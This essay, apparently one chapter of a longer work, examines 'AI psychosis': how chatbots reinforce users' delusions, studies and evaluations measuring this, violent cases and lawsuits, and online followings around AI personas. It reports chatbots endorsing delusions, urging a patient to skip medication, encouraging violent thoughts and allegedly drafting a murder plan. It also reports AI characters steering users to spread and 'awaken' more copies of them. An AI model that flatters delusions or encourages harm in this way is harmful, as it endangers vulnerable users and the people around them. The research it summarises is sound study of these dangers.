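An AI system can remain unchanged after its release while a person who uses it becomes ill. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, a pattern the press calls "AI psychosis". These patients were ordinary users, not leaders. But if one of them began to speak for the AI and other people listened, the group would have an unwell human at its centre, as Peoples Temple did.

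### How a chatbot can strengthen a suspicion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are watching him. The chatbot replies that his concern makes sense and suggests how they might be doing it. He takes this as confirmation from a neutral source, looks for more evidence and reports it in his next message. The chatbot's next reply draws on both his suspicion and its own earlier agreement, so it is likely to go further. He may also start to avoid people who would doubt him.

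Models learn to agree with people partly because developers train them using people's ratings of their answers. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, named this process "bidirectional belief amplification". They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot copies what personality to adopt, sometimes one that encouraged paranoia. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

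Real conversations provide better evidence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages, and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The researchers then estimated how much one delusional message raises the chance of another. In their model, the effect after t turns is:

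β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the strength of the effect at the start and λ is how quickly it fades. The effect is in log-odds, where zero means no change in the chance. For the user's effect on the chatbot, β is 5.68 and λ is 1.51. For the chatbot's effect on the user, β is 1.25 and λ is 0.86. The user's effect is more than four times as strong at first, but it fades faster. After three turns it is about 0.06, and the chatbot's is about 0.09.

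Both figures are small, but each party's effect on its own later messages lasts much longer. By the same formula, a delusional message from the chatbot still adds about 0.56 to the log-odds of another of its own three turns later, and the figure for the user is about 0.42. So a user tends to push the conversation towards a delusion, and the chatbot's own earlier replies then help to keep it there.

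The model fitted the logs better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user, but that does not prove that chatbots caused the delusions. A person whose illness was getting worse anyway might provoke wilder replies and then write wilder messages, which would look like influence in both directions. Many of the 19 users also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they do not represent the average user well.

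### Is it a shared delusion?

A conversation with a chatbot resembles the classic *folie à deux* at some steps more than at others.

| Step | Two people | A person and a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the delusion starts | With the dominant, ill person | Often with the user, though the chatbot may add to it |
| Why the other agrees | Dependence, and shared hopes or fears | Training that rewards agreement |
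| What the other believes | The delusion | Perhaps nothing, though its replies treat the delusion as true |
| Isolation | The two live together, cut off from others | The user may withdraw, but usually still lives among other people |
| Separation | The companion's belief often fades | A new conversation may reset the chatbot, but the user may still be ill |

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls the comparison "more figurative than accurate", partly because an AI is not insane and so cannot pass insanity on. It also points out that the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate condition. But the first objection treats the AI as the sick partner. In many conversations the user is closer to that role, since he brings the delusion and the chatbot goes along with it. Taking the chatbot away may then help him less than his family hopes, because in the classic cases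 it is the sick partner's companion who tends to recover after separation.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who spent hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors borrowed from the treatment of shared delusions. They helped him limit his chatbot use and join an in-person support group, and did not argue with him about whether Noah was right. His delusions became less intense over about three months. But the doctors had also switched him to long-acting injections, so he could no longer skip daily doses, and this may explain most of the improvement.

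In other cases the user had another reason to be unwell. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man whose mania came from drugs, and whose chatbot contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When her parents took her to hospital, she had delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. The chatbot may have shaped what she believed without making her ill.

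### How common is it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so Au Yeung and colleagues put this at roughly 560,000 people. Nobody outside the company has checked the estimate. It also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it does not measure how many people a chatbot harmed.

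Hospital records give a much smaller number. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the notes would miss cases where the doctor never asked about chatbots. The researchers say their figure converges with OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in a week.

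In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and in only three did it seem to bring on symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, so they may have had little experience of recognising a delusion. The researchers classed none of the cases as a delusion that patient and chatbot had developed together, the type closest to *folie à deux*. But they read doctors' notes, not the conversations, where this would be easiest to see.

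### How often do models go along with delusions?

Models differ greatly in how quickly they recognise that a user is becoming psychotic. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually became psychotic. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat this as a mental health problem within three to six days, and repeatedly advised him to stop talking to the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 took seven and 14 days, and never gave that advice. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models had not recognised the problem by day 30.

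Each model went through the script only once, and the invented user got worse whatever the model replied. The results show which models detected the decline, but not whether detecting it would have helped a real person.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 stretches of chat from 18 users who had experienced delusions, gave each model the conversation up to a message from the user, and had another AI judge the model's reply. A reply counted as delusional if it endorsed an implausible belief, claimed that the AI was sentient or exaggerated the AI's abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 64.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 50.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 15.6 per cent. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the figures are far higher than they would be in ordinary use.

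Longer conversations made some replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, and this rose to 41.1 per cent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Length seemed to matter little in the Assistant Axis experiments, but those stopped at 15 turns. A model that seems safe in a short test may therefore behave worse with someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

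### Violence after conversations with chatbots

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. The state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had supported Soelberg's belief that his mother and others were plotting against him. Because he is dead, no criminal court will examine how much the conversations influenced him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. Moore and colleagues cite the case as one where such conversations came before violence, but they do not claim that the conversations caused it.

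Dohnány and colleagues cite a BBC report on an earlier case. In 2021, after a chatbot had encouraged him, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. An English court sentenced him to nine years in 2023, but his conviction did not establish whether he would have done it without the chatbot.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of these cases. According to the paper's introduction and one of its figures, it encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of them. A sentence in the results gives 17 per cent for encouragement, possibly by confusion with the discouragement rate.

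One user in these logs believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. The user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In another exchange, a man who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that if he still wanted revenge, he could take it with her beside him. Moore and colleagues found a recurring fear of losing a chatbot that users believed was unique and conscious, and found that this fear seemed to feed delusions about developers. Most users who lost GPT-4o only protested, but the same kind of loss might give someone who is already psychotic a reason to kill.

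The logs come from very few people. Mehta's study and both of Moore's draw on largely the same 19 users, so they are not independent evidence.

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to violence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a claim that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalised plan to murder him. Other suits concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that a woman injured in the attack is suing OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss another woman's suit, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Encouraging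 an attack is different from strengthening a delusion, and a person can plan a shooting without being psychotic.

These are allegations, and the law is unsettled. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in late 2026, relatives of people who died by suicide still did not know whether they could hold the company responsible. Even if a court ruled against OpenAI, it might do so because of poor safeguards or a failure to warn, without deciding how much the conversations changed what a particular person did.

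All of these cases involve individuals rather than groups that had formed around an AI. But hospital records, donated chat logs and lawsuits usually deal with one user at a time, so such a group would be hard to find in them.

### Followings around AI characters

The best-known description of an AI following is Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and many belonged to people posting on behalf of AI characters. The characters claimed to be sentient and kept returning to spirals and recursion, so Lopez called them "Spiral Personas". In CivAI's version of the article, *Parasitic AI*, Lopez calls their ideology quasi-religious.

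Users spread these characters by posting text that other people can paste into their own chatbots to produce similar ones. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, calls these texts seeds and spores. The following is loosely organised. A believer can take part from home with a character of their own, without handing over money or obeying anyone. The size of the following is unclear because Lopez was looking for examples, not counting followers. One person can have several accounts, and some posts may be fiction or jokes.

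Lopez thinks that psychosis is the exception among these users and that many cases are fairly harmless. The article's main complaint is that the characters get people to promote the characters' own interests, such as "awakening" more of them. There is little sign of violence. The closest is a claim in *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a post written partly with AI, that during the campaign to keep GPT-4o, users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. This resembles the second-hand report about threatening messages from November 2025.

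A reader replying to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in danger, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts to a parasite. This interpretation is kinder to the users, but it does not make their group any safer. Someone who believes a chatbot is a person may think deleting one is murder, and people sometimes use violence to prevent what they see as murder.

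### Human spokesmen

A chatbot that led a group would probably need a human to choose its model, write its instructions, pay for the account and decide which of its replies mattered. People who post for Spiral Personas already do some of this. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' logs went further by trying to create a church and writing at length as a prophet who would unify figures from different religions.

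People with chatbot-related delusions might be drawn to this role. Au Yeung and colleagues report that the delusions in published cases are more often grandiose than persecutory, and that they often involve a spiritual awakening or a messianic mission. Most of these people will never find followers, but an AI that writes fluent scripture at any hour could make a prophet's work easier.

A spokesman can fall ill, take drugs or face arrest, so he could expose the group to the forms of decline that an AI lacks. His condition would also affect what the AI wrote. If he began to suspect a member of betraying the group, he could describe his suspicions to the chatbot, get it to agree and read the reply aloud as the AI's own judgment. Jones had to ask people to take his word about the snipers, but this spokesman could offer what looked like a second opinion.

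He could also lose the source of his authority overnight, while still in good health, if the AI's developer retired or changed the model. He would then face a crisis of charismatic authority much like Asahara's after the election and, like Asahara, he could blame enemies for it.

A spokesman for an AI would resemble Sheela, who spoke for Rajneesh during his silence. But the AI's followers could more easily check on their spokesman, by putting the same question to the same model and comparing the answers. A spokesman who wanted to prevent this could keep the only password, or teach that the AI tells the truth only through him. Either step would be a better warning sign than anything strange in the AI's prose. This danger is conjecture so far, because none of these accounts describes a spokesman whose decline led a group to violence.

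### What scattered users lack

Jonestown's residents lived together, so they could watch one another and report doubts. People who talk to chatbots in separate homes can't easily do this. A user who loses faith in a chatbot can close the app, and strangers on a forum can do little about it.

Another reason some models would make poor cult leaders is that they encourage users to leave. Jones called people who left traitors, but in the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the invented user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

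Separate conversations can still isolate people. The patient who talked to Noah described it as the only one who understood him, and isolation is one of Dawson's three conditions for this kind of violence. But a lonely person with a delusion can usually endanger only himself and the few people he can reach, as Soelberg did. The mass killing at Jonestown required a doctor, armed guards and parents who obeyed.

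This protection would weaken if some of these users moved in together, pooled their money and let one person control the AI. A small group would be enough, since Heaven's Gate had 39 people in the house when it ended.
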